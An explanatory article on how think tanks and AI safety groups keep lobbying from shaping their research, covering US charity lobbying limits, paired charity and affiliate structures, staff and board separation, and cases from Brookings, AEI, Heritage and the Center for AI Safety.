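# Firewalls and disclosure: how research organizations keep lobbying away from their findings

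## How lobbying priorities can reach research findings

Many organizations that publish research also want the law to change, or share directors, staff or donors with a group that does. A study may find evidence against a bill that colleagues have spent a year promoting, and those colleagues may have some say over what happens to the study. The main safeguards against this are separate legal entities, staff and boards; rules on money and conflicts of interest; disclosure of funding; and review before publication.

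### The organizations and the terms

Think tanks are the most familiar case. A Columbia University library guide, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, calls "think tank" an imprecise phrase for nonprofit organizations that analyse public policy and often argue for solutions. One scholar cited in Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016) points out that they differ widely in how they divide their effort between research and advocacy. A national academy is a body of scientists, elected by existing members for their work, that governments ask for advice. The US National Academies usually respond through committees of volunteer experts who study a question and write a report.

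Advocacy is any public argument for a policy. Lobbying is narrower and has an exact definition in the US tax rule *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). A charity lobbies directly when it communicates with a legislator, refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. It engages in grass roots lobbying when it communicates with the public, refers to specific legislation, expresses a view on it and encourages people to act, for instance by giving a senator's telephone number. A newsletter article that praises a pending tax bill without encouraging readers to act on it is therefore advocacy and not grass roots lobbying.

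Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, which the federal Office of Research Integrity quotes in its casebook, a conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, so a researcher can have a conflict without doing anything wrong. For a researcher, the primary interest is sound knowledge and the secondary interest is usually money. Scholars disagree about whether convictions also count. The National Academies' *Patient Outcomes Research Teams (PORTS)* (1991) warned that attachment to a theory can affect judgment, and that a professional conflict need not be conscious. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* disagrees, arguing that everyone has a history and professional interests, whereas a sponsor's money amplifies one set of interests across a whole field.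 The dispute matters for advocacy groups because a lobbying priority is often a conviction.

A firewall is a rule or structure that stops the people responsible for lobbying or fundraising from shaping research.

AI safety groups work to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some are evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that develops tests for dangerous abilities. Evaluators test AI companies' models or review the companies' safety claims. Policy think tanks write reports and proposals for legislators and officials, and campaign groups organize public pressure. Some groups combine these roles, either within one organization or through an affiliate, which is a legally separate body that shares directors, staff, name or money. Readers expect a campaign group to take a side, but when they use an evaluator's results, they assume it would also have published unwelcome ones. If a lobbying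 affiliate makes readers doubt this, the evaluator's credibility suffers more than a campaign group's would.

### Five points of entry

Most of the evidence on how outside priorities enter research concerns industry. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications and found companies in eight sectors, including tobacco, alcohol and pharmaceuticals, using the same strategies. Companies paid for "safe" research, controlled design and analysis, suppressed unfavourable papers and promoted favourable ones. The review does not estimate how often companies use these methods. It also concerns firms protecting profits, a motive that most advocacy groups lack. But good intentions can distort research too. *White hat bias* (2010) documents distortion for seemingly righteous ends in research on how sweetened drinks and breastfeeding affect obesity, and judges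 it enough to mislead readers.

A hypothetical case shows where lobbying priorities can influence research findings. Larkfield, a research charity, studies AI and persuasion. Its affiliate, Larkfield Action, lobbies for a bill requiring labels on all political messages written by AI, arguing that labels make the messages less persuasive. Larkfield's researchers run an experiment with 2,000 volunteers and find that the messages shift readers' opinions by five points on a 100-point scale, with or without a label. This result weakens the main argument for the bill, though labels might still serve another purpose.

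Lobbying priorities can affect which questions researchers study. Larkfield might never have run that experiment, because its affiliate would have preferred a survey on whether voters want labels. Most voters would probably say yes, and the survey would be accurate, but it would not show whether labels work. Industry has benefited from such choices. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a count of food-industry research projects in which 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% the consumption of highly processed food. According to internal documents from 1959 to 1971, discussed in *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, the sugar industry funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and so drew attention away from eating less sugar. Donors to think tanks can be more direct. In *How Think Tanks Amplify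 Corporate America’s Influence*, the New York Times reporters Lipton and Williams (2016) quote Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, who was raising money for research on armed drones when a potential backer asked whether she was going to say that drones were bad.

The safeguard at this stage is to set an acceptance rule, which states whose money a group will take and on what terms, and to let the researchers set the research agenda. The form of the money also matters. A speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) argued that a think tank's autonomy depends more on whether grants cover general costs or a single project than on who gives them.

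Once the experiment is under way, lobbying priorities can still influence its method and framing. Larkfield could measure whether readers notice the label, or whether they say they trust the message less, and leave out whether their opinions change. Either measure is defensible and would probably help the bill. High technical standards do not remove the problem. Industry-funded studies in medicine and related fields tend to favour the sponsor's product even after researchers control for other biases in method, according to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, and the framing of the question is one likely reason. For example, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded clinical trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of the same drug, so the company avoided comparison with a rival's treatment. Larkfield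 can protect itself by publishing its measures and analysis plan before it collects data, keeping Larkfield Action's staff out of the design, and recusing anyone with a conflict of interest from the work.

The wording of the conclusions can still change after the data are in. In its draft, Larkfield states that the label made no measurable difference to opinion. After comments from Larkfield Action, it changes the sentence to "labels inform readers and are a promising first step" but leaves every number in the report the same. Bero (2018), in *Meta-research matters*, uses "spin" to mean reporting that distorts the interpretation of results and makes them look more favourable than they are.

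Lipton and Williams reviewed documents from more than a dozen think tanks and found that some had discussed likely conclusions with donors before the research was complete, and had shared drafts with donors whose opinions then helped shape the final reports. The investigation centred on the Brookings Institution, whose executives denied compromising its integrity and supplied reports that they said challenged a donor's position. The usual safeguard is publication review, in which independent experts compare the conclusions with the data before release and the authors keep the final say over the text.

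Lobbying priorities can also affect when a sound report comes out, or whether it comes out at all. If a committee votes on the labelling bill in May, Larkfield can hold the experiment's results until June for further checks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report alleging that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research team. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who left the team and now works at METR, reportedly wrote in an internal message that the team was close to functioning as the company's advocacy arm. The chief economist who ran the team reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, a former political adviser. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish on the risks of advanced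 AI.

The claim that OpenAI's economic research is drifting into advocacy rests on mostly anonymous testimony. The extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* attributes it to four unnamed people and includes the company's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope. The team's own account of its work, OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, lists layoffs and changes in work among the things the team measures, which is evidence against a simple ban on awkward questions. The post does not explain who decides whether a finding is published. An advance commitment to publish every result by a set date, with no veto for the sponsor or the affiliate, would settle that.

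Lobbying priorities can also lead to a study being released early. In 2017, University of Washington researchers commissioned by the city of Seattle found that the city's minimum wage law had cost low-wage workers an average of $125 a month in 2016. Hourly pay had risen by about 3%, but hours had fallen by 9% (Fortune, 2017). The mayor's office had seen an early draft and shared it with Michael Reich, a Berkeley economist, whose own study found that the law had raised restaurant workers' pay without reducing employment. Reich's study appeared a week before the Washington one. Seattle Weekly's *Emails Show Mayor’s Office and Berkeley Economist Coordinated Release* describes him planning the message and the date with mayoral staff, a public relations agency and a think tank that campaigns for a $15 minimum wage. The city said it had asked a well-known specialist to check the draft's methodology,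 according to The Daily Herald. The coordination affected which result the public saw first, but it doesn't show that either study was wrong.

Selective promotion is harder to detect because every document may be accurate. Larkfield posts its experiment online without a press release but sends every committee member an old survey showing that voters like labels. The eCFR rules contain a similar example, in which an organization broadcasts two television programmes on pesticides, one for restrictions and one against. Together the programmes count as balanced research, but not if the one for restrictions airs at eight on a Thursday evening and the one against airs at seven on a Sunday morning.

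Lipton and Williams found that in 2014, while seeking a $50,000 donation from the home builder Lennar, Brookings wrote that it was ready to "provide public validation" through media coverage for San Francisco's efforts, which included Lennar's redevelopment project. Brookings responded that its scholars had also promoted projects whose developers gave it nothing. Research organizations can guard against this directly by using separate spokespeople for research and lobbying, and by giving welcome and unwelcome results equal publicity. Disclosing who paid, how much and for what at least lets readers see who gains from what an organization chooses to publicize.

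### Two senses in which a safeguard can work

A safeguard may make findings less biased, and it may give readers better reason to trust them. People in medicine have long treated these as separate concerns. For example, a 2009 National Academies report lists research integrity and public trust separately among the things that conflicts of interest threaten.

Research findings can improve without becoming more credible to outsiders, and the reverse is also true. Suppose Larkfield forbids its lobbyists any contact with a study in progress and enforces the rule strictly, but never mentions it in public. Its findings improve, but outsiders have no more reason to believe them. Now suppose Larkfield has no such rule but prints on the first page of each report that its affiliate lobbies for the labelling bill. Readers know to scrutinize the conclusions, but these may be as slanted as before. *Moving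 towards less biased research* criticizes medical journals on similar grounds, arguing that a system that stops at disclosure implies that financial ties are often acceptable as long as they are visible, and leaves a large body of published work under suspicion.

Disclosure can make a reader's trust better founded by lowering it, as when someone learns about Larkfield Action and becomes more cautious. But a safeguard that exists mainly on paper can raise trust without justifying it. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris International, claimed to meet proposed standards for tobacco-funded research. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* calls that claim disingenuous because the foundation began with no external oversight.

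### Whether to combine research and advocacy at all

Research has little effect on policy unless it reaches the people who write laws. The Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector* criticizes the sector's secrecy about money, but it also credits think tank experts with turning abstract concepts into regulations and laws and with testifying regularly before Congress. The people who know the evidence best are also well placed to tell lawmakers what it does not support. In *A conversation with Partisan Policy Networks author Zachary Albert*, Albert, a political scientist, tells Hartmann that the Heritage Foundation's founders, former congressional staffers, wanted a think tank that politicians would find useful, and that others copied its success.

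Supporters of combining research with lobbying can also argue that an organization that states its position openly may mislead readers less than one that claims to have none. Early think tanks presented their work as objective expertise above politics. Conservatives in the 1970s saw that expertise as a vehicle for liberal policy, and Albert thinks they were partly right. Under the eCFR rules, a study may back a bill and still qualify as "nonpartisan" research if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and does not directly urge them to act on the bill. Strict separation also harms public debate if journalists discount good evidence because of where it comes from. A commentary in Common Dreams (2016) asked whether important issues go uncovered simply because the expertise comes from an advocacy organization.

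A group that has promised its donors and allies a bill has reason to dislike evidence against it. That dislike can influence every stage of research, from choosing the question to writing the press release, even if nobody lies. Creating a separate legal entity for lobbying does not necessarily change this. In his sample of 65 influential US think tanks, Albert found that those founded since the 1990s were more likely than not to lobby or to have an affiliate free to do so. Staff he interviewed told him that the two entities work "hand in glove", and he concluded that there is "almost no firewall" between them. His interviews provide evidence about how these organizations operate but do not measure bias in the findings.

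The damage may also spread to groups that behave well, because readers who cannot tell a careful group from a careless one have reason to discount both. James McGann, who studied think tanks at the University of Pennsylvania, told Roll Call for its 2012 article *Think Tanks or Partisan Advocates?* that the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress had endangered the whole think tank community by blurring the line between research and politics.

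Much of the benefit of combining research and lobbying does not depend on giving lobbyists influence over a study. Researchers can testify about a published finding, and lobbyists can cite it, without any lobbyist having seen a draft or chosen the release date. Choosing the question is the difficult part, because the conversations between researchers and lobbyists that make research useful to lawmakers can also steer it away from unwelcome answers. At Larkfield, the best reason for running the experiment was that the committee's vote depended on whether labels work, and a complete ban on contact would have kept the researchers from hearing this from their own colleagues.

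## Separate legal entities and the limits on charity lobbying

Larkfield and Larkfield Action are separate organizations because US tax law subsidizes charitable work but only a limited amount of lobbying. Larkfield is a charity, exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. Larkfield Action is a social welfare organization, exempt under section 501(c)(4). Its donors get no deduction, and it does not have to name them publicly. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), a 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without limit and may also take part in election campaigns, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity.

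The limit on charity lobbying grew out of a dispute over birth control. Fei and Gorovitz (2019), in *Practitioner Perspectives on Using § 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying*, describe how a court in 1930 denied charitable status to the American Birth Control League because it had urged legislators and the public to repeal laws against contraception. Four years later Congress wrote into the tax code that "no substantial part" of a charity's activities may be attempts to influence legislation. Dale and Manny (2019), in *Social Welfare Organizations*, treat this limit as one of the burdens that come with the tax benefits of charitable status. The law professor Brian Galle writes in *Charities in politics* that federal law significantly limits charities' political activities, "but no one really knows why".

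In Regan v. Taxation With Representation (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on charity lobbying because Congress is free not to subsidize lobbying. The Court noted that a charity could still lobby through a separately incorporated affiliate if records showed that deductible gifts had not paid for the lobbying. On this view, the two entities exist to keep subsidized money out of lobbying, which leaves open whether they also keep lobbying out of research.

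### How much a charity may lobby

A charity that makes no other choice falls under the original "no substantial part" test, which has no fixed threshold. Fei and Gorovitz, lawyers who advise nonprofits, cite a 1955 decision that lobbying was not substantial when it took less than 5% of a charity's time and effort. Later courts doubted that any percentage could settle the question. In a 1964 case, the organization had very little contact with legislators, but the court also counted the time the organization had spent forming its positions and deciding whether to lobby. That reading is awkward for a research group because most of its job is working out what the evidence supports. Fei and Gorovitz find that many charities avoid lobbying they could legally do because they fear misjudging the limit.

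In 1976 Congress added section 501(h), which offers an optional test that measures only spending. A charity can choose it by filing a short form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, at any time during the tax year. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* explains that churches and private foundations cannot use this test.

The allowance depends on a charity's exempt-purpose spending. This is roughly what it spends on its charitable work, including administration and the lobbying itself but leaving out a separate fundraising unit. The rates, in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, fall as spending rises. For a research charity that spends $5 million a year, the calculation is:

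| Exempt-purpose spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3.5 million | 5% | $175,000 |
| **Total: $5 million** | | **$400,000** |

The charity may spend all $400,000 on direct lobbying, but no more than a quarter of it, $100,000, on grass roots lobbying.

A charity's lobbying allowance stops growing at $1 million, which it reaches when its exempt-purpose spending reaches $17 million. The $5 million charity can devote 8% of its spending to lobbying, but a $100 million charity only 1%. The cap dates from 1976 and does not rise with inflation. Large research organizations thus have the most to gain from an affiliate, although Fei and Gorovitz note that a very large charity may be able to lobby more under the vaguer original test.

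A charity that overspends pays a tax of 25% on the excess. If it breaks both limits, the tax applies to the larger excess. Suppose the $5 million charity spends $460,000 on lobbying, including $180,000 on grass roots lobbying. It exceeds the overall limit by $60,000 and the grass roots limit by $80,000, so it owes 25% of $80,000, or $20,000.

A charity can lose its tax exemption if its lobbying exceeds the permitted amounts by more than 50% over four years, according to USLegal. For a charity that spends a steady $5 million a year, that means more than $2.4 million of lobbying in four years. A charity that loses its status this way cannot become a 501(c)(4) organization, because the tax code bars it from that status too. Under the original test, a charity that loses its exemption owes 5% of all its lobbying spending for the year. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity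 would probably lose its status as a result, can owe another 5%.

A charity cannot escape the cap by dividing itself into several charities. Section 4911 adds their lobbying together if one of them can control another's position on legislation, either through its governing documents or through votes on its board. But this applies only to groups of 501(c)(3) charities, so nothing Larkfield Action spends on the labelling bill from its own funds counts toward Larkfield's allowance, even if Larkfield chooses the affiliate's entire board.

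### When research counts as lobbying

Most research does not count toward these limits. Under the eCFR rules, a charity that has chosen the spending test may publish "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" without counting the cost as lobbying. The rules define this as an "independent and objective exposition" of a subject and give examples about pesticides. In one, a consultant's fact sheet supporting several bills to restrict pesticides fails because it omits the experiments that do not support its conclusions. In another, a report that calls for prompt regulation qualifies because it also sets out the benefits of pesticides and the cost of doing without them. A study may name the undecided senators on the relevant committee, but it may not tell readers to write to them.

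Fei and Gorovitz explain that, under this exception, a charity may draft a model law, place it in a longer document with enough facts for readers to reach their own conclusions, and send the document to legislators without incurring any lobbying cost. A separate exception covers technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing, and they suggest that a charity can arrange to receive such a request. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends the research exception to nonprofits as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses".

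However, the cost of a report can later become lobbying spending. Suppose Larkfield, with a budget of $5 million, spends $80,000 on a survey report that supports the labelling bill and gives it to 50 people. Two months later, it emails the report to 10,000 more and asks them to call their senators. The whole $80,000 will probably count as grass roots lobbying, along with the cost of the email, which would use up most of Larkfield's $100,000 grass roots allowance.

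This is the "subsequent use" rule, and Alliance for Justice's *When Must Non-Lobbying Materials Be Retroactively Counted as Grassroots Lobbying?* (2026) sets out four conditions for it:

- The original report expresses a view on specific legislation but does not directly urge readers to act.
- The charity later uses it in a grass roots message that does.
- The charity had no primary purpose other than lobbying when it produced the report.
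- It paid for the report less than six months before that first lobbying use.

Larkfield could avoid the charge by first distributing the report widely without the appeal, or by waiting. In one of the guide's examples, a group pays $1,000 for a report in January and $500 in February, then uses it for grass roots lobbying in August, and only the $500 counts as a lobbying expense. The rule never applies to direct lobbying, so Larkfield could send the report to senators within a week and urge them to support the bill, and the research cost would not count toward its lobbying total.

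Giving the report to Larkfield Action to send out would not necessarily help. If the report had only a small distribution before it was used for lobbying, the IRS considers whether the group that used it is related to the group that wrote it. If the groups are unrelated, the IRS needs clear and convincing evidence, including evidence of cooperation, to conclude that the report's main purpose was lobbying.

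The rule gives charities a financial reason to let outsiders see their evidence before a lobbying campaign begins. In another eCFR example, an organization spends $5,000 on a detailed report intended mainly for a lobbying campaign. The $5,000 counts as lobbying spending if the organization only keeps copies at its office before mailing the report with an appeal to contact legislators, but not if it first sends the report to universities and newspapers and advertises it in its newsletter. However, the example also shows that a report written for a lobbying campaign can still qualify as nonpartisan research.

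### What the two entities may share

A charity may give money to its affiliate, but the restrictions on the money still apply. Fei and Gorovitz explain that the charity needs a written agreement limiting the grant to charitable activities, and that it must oversee how the affiliate spends the money. If the agreement permits lobbying, the grant counts toward the charity's own lobbying allowance for the year it makes the grant. If Larkfield gives its affiliate $150,000 for direct lobbying, it has $250,000 of its $400,000 allowance left.

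Larkfield could instead fund non-lobbying work, such as public education. For a grant to qualify as restricted under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 56.4911–5* (2020), the donor must limit it to a specific project that serves the donor's own non-lobbying purposes, and keep records to prove it. But if Larkfield Action had already set aside $150,000 of its own for public education, the grant frees that sum for lobbying. An affiliate may also save charity grants over several years and spend them when an important bill comes up, unless the grant agreement forbids it. Charitable money may not support the affiliate's election work, directly or indirectly.

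Private foundations pay a tax on any lobbying, which in effect bans it, but they may support charities that lobby. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* states that a general grant is not taxable even if the charity later uses it for lobbying, as long as the foundation did not earmark it for that purpose. A grant for a specific project may not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. Suppose Larkfield plans a $300,000 project that includes $60,000 of lobbying. One foundation could give at most $240,000, but two could give $150,000 each and cover the whole budget, including the lobbying.

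Most pairs also share employees and offices, and each entity has to pay its share. Usually the charity employs the staff, some of whom work part-time on the affiliate's business and record their hours for each organization. The affiliate then reimburses the charity. If Larkfield's employees together spend 10% of their time on Larkfield Action's work, the affiliate might pay its share of their salaries and 10% of the rent and utilities. When an employee lobbies for the charity itself, federal regulations count part of her pay and a portion of general overhead toward the charity's lobbying allowance. Fei and Gorovitz report that staff typically resist filling out the time sheets these calculations require.

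Advisers tell charities with lobbying affiliates to aim for "maximum feasible separation". Each organization should have its own corporation, governing body, minutes, bank account and legal name, although the names may share a brand. The organizations often have to train staff not to write "we" when describing the work of both. Without enough separation, the IRS might attribute the affiliate's lobbying to the charity, which could then face a tax bill or lose its exemption.

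These precautions protect the charity's tax status, but a research firewall would need different ones. A Larkfield analyst may draft her affiliate's lobbying letter in the morning and analyse the labelling experiment in the afternoon, provided that Larkfield Action pays for her time on the letter. Fei and Gorovitz also recommend that the charity keep the power to appoint and remove most of the affiliate's directors, so that the two organizations continue to serve a common purpose. That is sensible advice for a campaign, but a common purpose might bias research findings.

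### Pairs among think tanks

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank and a charity, launched Heritage Action for America as its 501(c)(4) affiliate in 2010. Heritage Action lobbies and publishes a scorecard of how members of Congress vote. The liberal Center for American Progress has a similar affiliate, the Center for American Progress Action Fund, which published the news site ThinkProgress for years. In both pairs, donors can deduct gifts that support the charity's research, and the affiliate can lobby without a spending limit.

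Most of the think tanks in Albert's sample that were founded before 1990 have neither lobbied nor acquired such an affiliate, unlike the newer ones. He counts a charity that occasionally lobbies within its own limit the same as one with a large campaigning affiliate. He also divides only 65 think tanks by decade of founding, so the figure for any one decade is based on few organizations.

Albert found almost no firewall within such pairs. He argues, in a passage from his book that Hartmann quotes, that groups form them because they want to campaign directly while keeping the "legal and popular patina" of a think tank. Fei and Gorovitz, who help clients set up these pairs and view them more favorably, list the "charity halo effect" among the advantages. If this effect makes readers trust the research more, it does so whether or not the research is protected from the lobbying.

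### The legal form of AI safety groups

Some AI safety groups use the paired structure, and others operate as a single charity. The Center for AI Safety, a charity that publishes technical research, has a 501(c)(4) affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund was among the main organizations behind SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* lists one person, its executive director Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff in Congress.

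A charity with a lobbying affiliate can still work on policy itself. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes the center as a nonprofit "conducting research and advocacy". Kim's job as president includes leading both its research and its growing engagement with policymakers. The announcement also introduced the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organization "at CAIS" that will provide research and analysis to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. None of this is lobbying unless someone expresses a view on specific legislation. Much of the contact between research and policy therefore stays within the center, even though it has a separate Action Fund.

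Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation in Washington, has the reverse arrangement. It is a 501(c)(4) and is better known than its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. Fei and Gorovitz note that a pair led by the 501(c)(4) can generally share a brand and resources more easily. This arrangement is also more open in one respect, because the name readers recognize is that of the organization that lobbies.

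The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and funds research, is a charity and lobbies in its own name. Its lobbying must stay within the limits for charities, however large its budget. Readers can see that the organization publishing a report is also the one seeking the law. But because research and lobbying are inside one corporation, only internal rules can separate them.

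Public records can show how much these groups lobby. Charities report their lobbying to the IRS on Schedule C of Form 990, their annual return, and organizations that employ federal lobbyists file public reports listing the issues they worked on and the money they spent. For the Center for AI Safety, readers need the records of both entities to see all of the lobbying. Neither kind of record includes whether a lobbyist commented on a draft or asked to delay a result.

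### What the tax rules leave alone

Of the spending rules, the exception for nonpartisan research comes closest to regulating findings, because it requires a document to be objective and complete. A charity whose report fails this test has not broken the law, but it may have to count the report's cost as lobbying. The IRS judges the finished document and its distribution, and has no general rule on how researchers reached their conclusions. In one of the eCFR's pesticide examples, a group pays a professor for a study without controlling what he writes. In other examples, organizations with a clear position on a bill write their own studies, and these also qualify.

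Larkfield could therefore let its lobbyists influence nearly every stage of a study, from the choice of question to the release date, without breaking these rules. The softened conclusion about labels would probably be allowed too, because the report contains every number. Some selective promotion might break the rules, since a charity may not direct research only to people interested in one side of an issue, but the penalty would still be that more of its spending counted as lobbying.

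Faith Stevelman, a professor at New York Law School, argues that charity law already demands more than this and that many think tanks break it. Her article *Uncharitable Think Tanks* (2025) focuses on organizations that deny climate change and obstruct climate legislation. In the abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Stevelman*, she accuses think tanks of breaching the standards for educational material, benefiting private parties, campaigning in elections and lobbying beyond their limits. She also argues that Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration, is probably unlawful as the work of a charity. Heritage already had an affiliate, Heritage Action, when it produced the plan, but the charity still did the disputed work.

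Others read the law more permissively. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Extension*, a response to questions from a congressional committee, calls it a widespread misapprehension that charities must avoid positions that consistently match one party's. The law does prohibit them from supporting or opposing candidates. This is a good reply to the complaint that a think tank is partisan, but it does not answer Stevelman's charges about misleading content and private benefit, which depend on what particular organizations published and whom it helped.

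Stevelman proposes that the IRS treat modern think tanks as 501(c)(4) organizations. Their donors would lose the tax deduction, and the think tanks would lose the credibility that she believes comes from official recognition as educators. Readers would then understand more accurately what they were reading. But the findings might not improve, because the legal standards for educational content would no longer apply.

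Stricter enforcement of those standards is also risky. Albert pointed out to Hartmann that critics can easily dismiss any subjective decision by officials about a think tank's political activity as political. *Symmetry and Speech* (2026) describes President Trump's 2025 threat to Harvard's tax exemption and his administration's later threats to nonprofits that advocate on subjects such as climate change and Palestinian rights, and argues that these threats violate the First Amendment. If tax officials could withdraw a charity's status because they judged its research dishonest, an administration could use that power against charities whose conclusions it disliked. This is a strong reason to let research organizations protect their own findings, even though tax law then gives readers little assurance about how those findings were produced.

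### The comparison with UK charity rules

UK law has no equivalent of the 501(h) formula. In England and Wales, where the Charity Commission regulates charities, an organization set up for a political purpose, such as changing a particular law, cannot be a charity. A charity with another purpose, such as education, may campaign for a change in the law that would advance that purpose. Campaigning must not become the charity's sole and continuing activity, and the charity must not support a political party. An English Larkfield might itself be able to campaign for the labelling bill, without a fixed spending limit, if its trustees could show that this served its charitable purpose. It would have less need for an affiliate, although some British organizations keep both a charity and a campaigning company.

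The Commission also looks more directly at content. In its guidance, it expects campaign material to be factually accurate and to have a legitimate evidence base. In February 2019 it issued an official warning to the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank and registered charity, over a report on trade after Brexit that it considered too political. It withdrew the warning later that year.

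## Separate staff, boards and spokespeople

The same person could run both Larkfield and Larkfield Action without breaking the tax rules on separation. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive also runs Larkfield Action, sets the research director's salary and has promised donors that the labelling bill will pass this year. She could influence the labelling experiment without interfering in it, because the researchers would already know which result she hoped for.

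Separate boards are the first remedy, although lawyers advise a charity to appoint most of its affiliate's directors. Larkfield could follow that advice without sharing any directors with Larkfield Action. Its board would appoint outsiders to govern the affiliate, and nobody from the affiliate would sit on Larkfield's board. Larkfield could then steer the lobbying without giving the lobbyists a vote on research. Its directors would still want the affiliate to succeed, so they should also leave decisions about individual studies to the research director.

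Researchers need a manager who is not responsible for passing the bill, and performance reviews that do not reward them for helping it pass. Few research groups would pay a bonus for a committee vote, but a vaguer goal can create the same incentive. Suppose Larkfield scores its researchers on "policy impact" by counting how often lawmakers cite a report in support of a bill. The survey showing that voters like labels will score higher than the experiment showing that labels make no difference.

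Rules on who speaks for the organization matter most once results are public. If a Larkfield researcher presents the experiment to a committee and then asks it to pass the bill, the members cannot easily separate the evidence from the campaign. Larkfield could have researchers answer questions about their findings and leave requests for votes to Larkfield Action's staff.

### Three ways to divide research from lobbying

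An organization can avoid much of this work by not lobbying at all. Brookings forbids its personnel to lobby, promote a donor's interests or do anything that would require registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law on political work for foreign interests. A ban like this leaves no lobbying team to pressure researchers. Brookings scholars still make policy recommendations and testify before Congress, which the ban does not cover.

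Brookings combines its ban with a rule that the institution takes no positions on issues. Each publication represents only its authors' conclusions, and scholars make the final decisions on method, analysis and presentation.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, has relied more heavily on the distinction between scholar and institution. It "takes no institutional positions on policy issues", according to a statement quoted in *American Enterprise Institute* (2019). DeSmog, a website critical of groups that oppose climate policy, quotes AEI in its profile *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)* as stating that its charitable status generally prohibits it from trying to influence legislation. The tax rules are less strict and let a charity lobby within limits. AEI adds that its scholars often take their own positions, including explicit advocacy for or against bills.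 A scholar who urged senators to vote for a bill would probably break Brookings' rule, but AEI's wording seems to permit this if she spoke only for herself.

A no-positions rule makes unwelcome findings easier to publish. If Larkfield had no official view on labels, the experiment's results would disappoint some colleagues without contradicting their employer, and another Larkfield researcher could publish a paper defending the bill. But an institution can still publish consistently on one side if it hires only people who agree with one another.

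Shared leadership with divided duties is the least strict of the three designs and probably the cheapest for two small organizations. One chief executive or board oversees both research and lobbying, and different managers run them. How well this separates research from lobbying depends on how much lobbying the shared leader does. If Larkfield's chief executive only approves Larkfield Action's budget, she has less reason to resent the experiment than if she spends her weeks persuading senators to support the bill.

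### Scholars with a second job

None of these designs is enough if researchers bring in priorities from an outside employer. In *Think Tank Scholar or Corporate Consultant?*, Lipton, Confessore and Williams (2016) examined 75 think tanks for the New York Times and found dozens of scholars who did think tank research while corporations paid them to help shape government policy. Some were registered lobbyists, and others were consultants or sat on corporate boards. They only sometimes disclosed these roles.

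Jeffrey Eisenach, a visiting scholar at AEI, campaigned against net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or restrict websites. He was also a paid consultant for the internet provider Verizon. In 2014 he told a Senate committee that he was appearing as an AEI scholar and that his views were his own. His written testimony named his consulting firm but not Verizon. He also used his AEI email address to seek meetings with the officials writing the rules. However, he had also written two papers for Facebook, which supported net neutrality.

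An AEI spokeswoman saw no conflict in Eisenach's roles. She said AEI required scholars to report their outside activities each year but had not tried to influence or constrain that work. Another visiting fellow, Roger Zakheim, contributed to an AEI report that called for stronger ground forces and combat vehicles while lobbying for BAE Systems, which makes such vehicles. The report did not mention his lobbying. AEI's no-positions rule could not have prevented either problem, because it limits what the institution may say and leaves scholars free to serve outside clients.

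Other institutions were more willing to change. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a senior associate who was also a lobbyist had hosted a panel on border checks at foreign airports. He did not mention that Toronto's airport authority, whose head was one of the speakers, had paid his firm $130,000 the previous year. The center called the event a "lapse in oversight" and no longer lists him. The Urban Institute decided that scholars with outside jobs must describe them in their writings. The Peterson Institute for International Economics went furthest. It banned outside jobs directly related to a scholar's field and dismissed three scholars who held them. Its president, Adam Posen, stressed that they had done nothing wrong.

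Brookings ended its relationship with the economist Robert Litan in 2015. Its president wrote that Litan's testimony to a Senate committee, based on a study he did as a private consultant, gave the false impression that Brookings was involved. Brookings (2016) defended its independence in its reply to the Times series and said it had strong conflict-of-interest policies, which it regularly reviewed.

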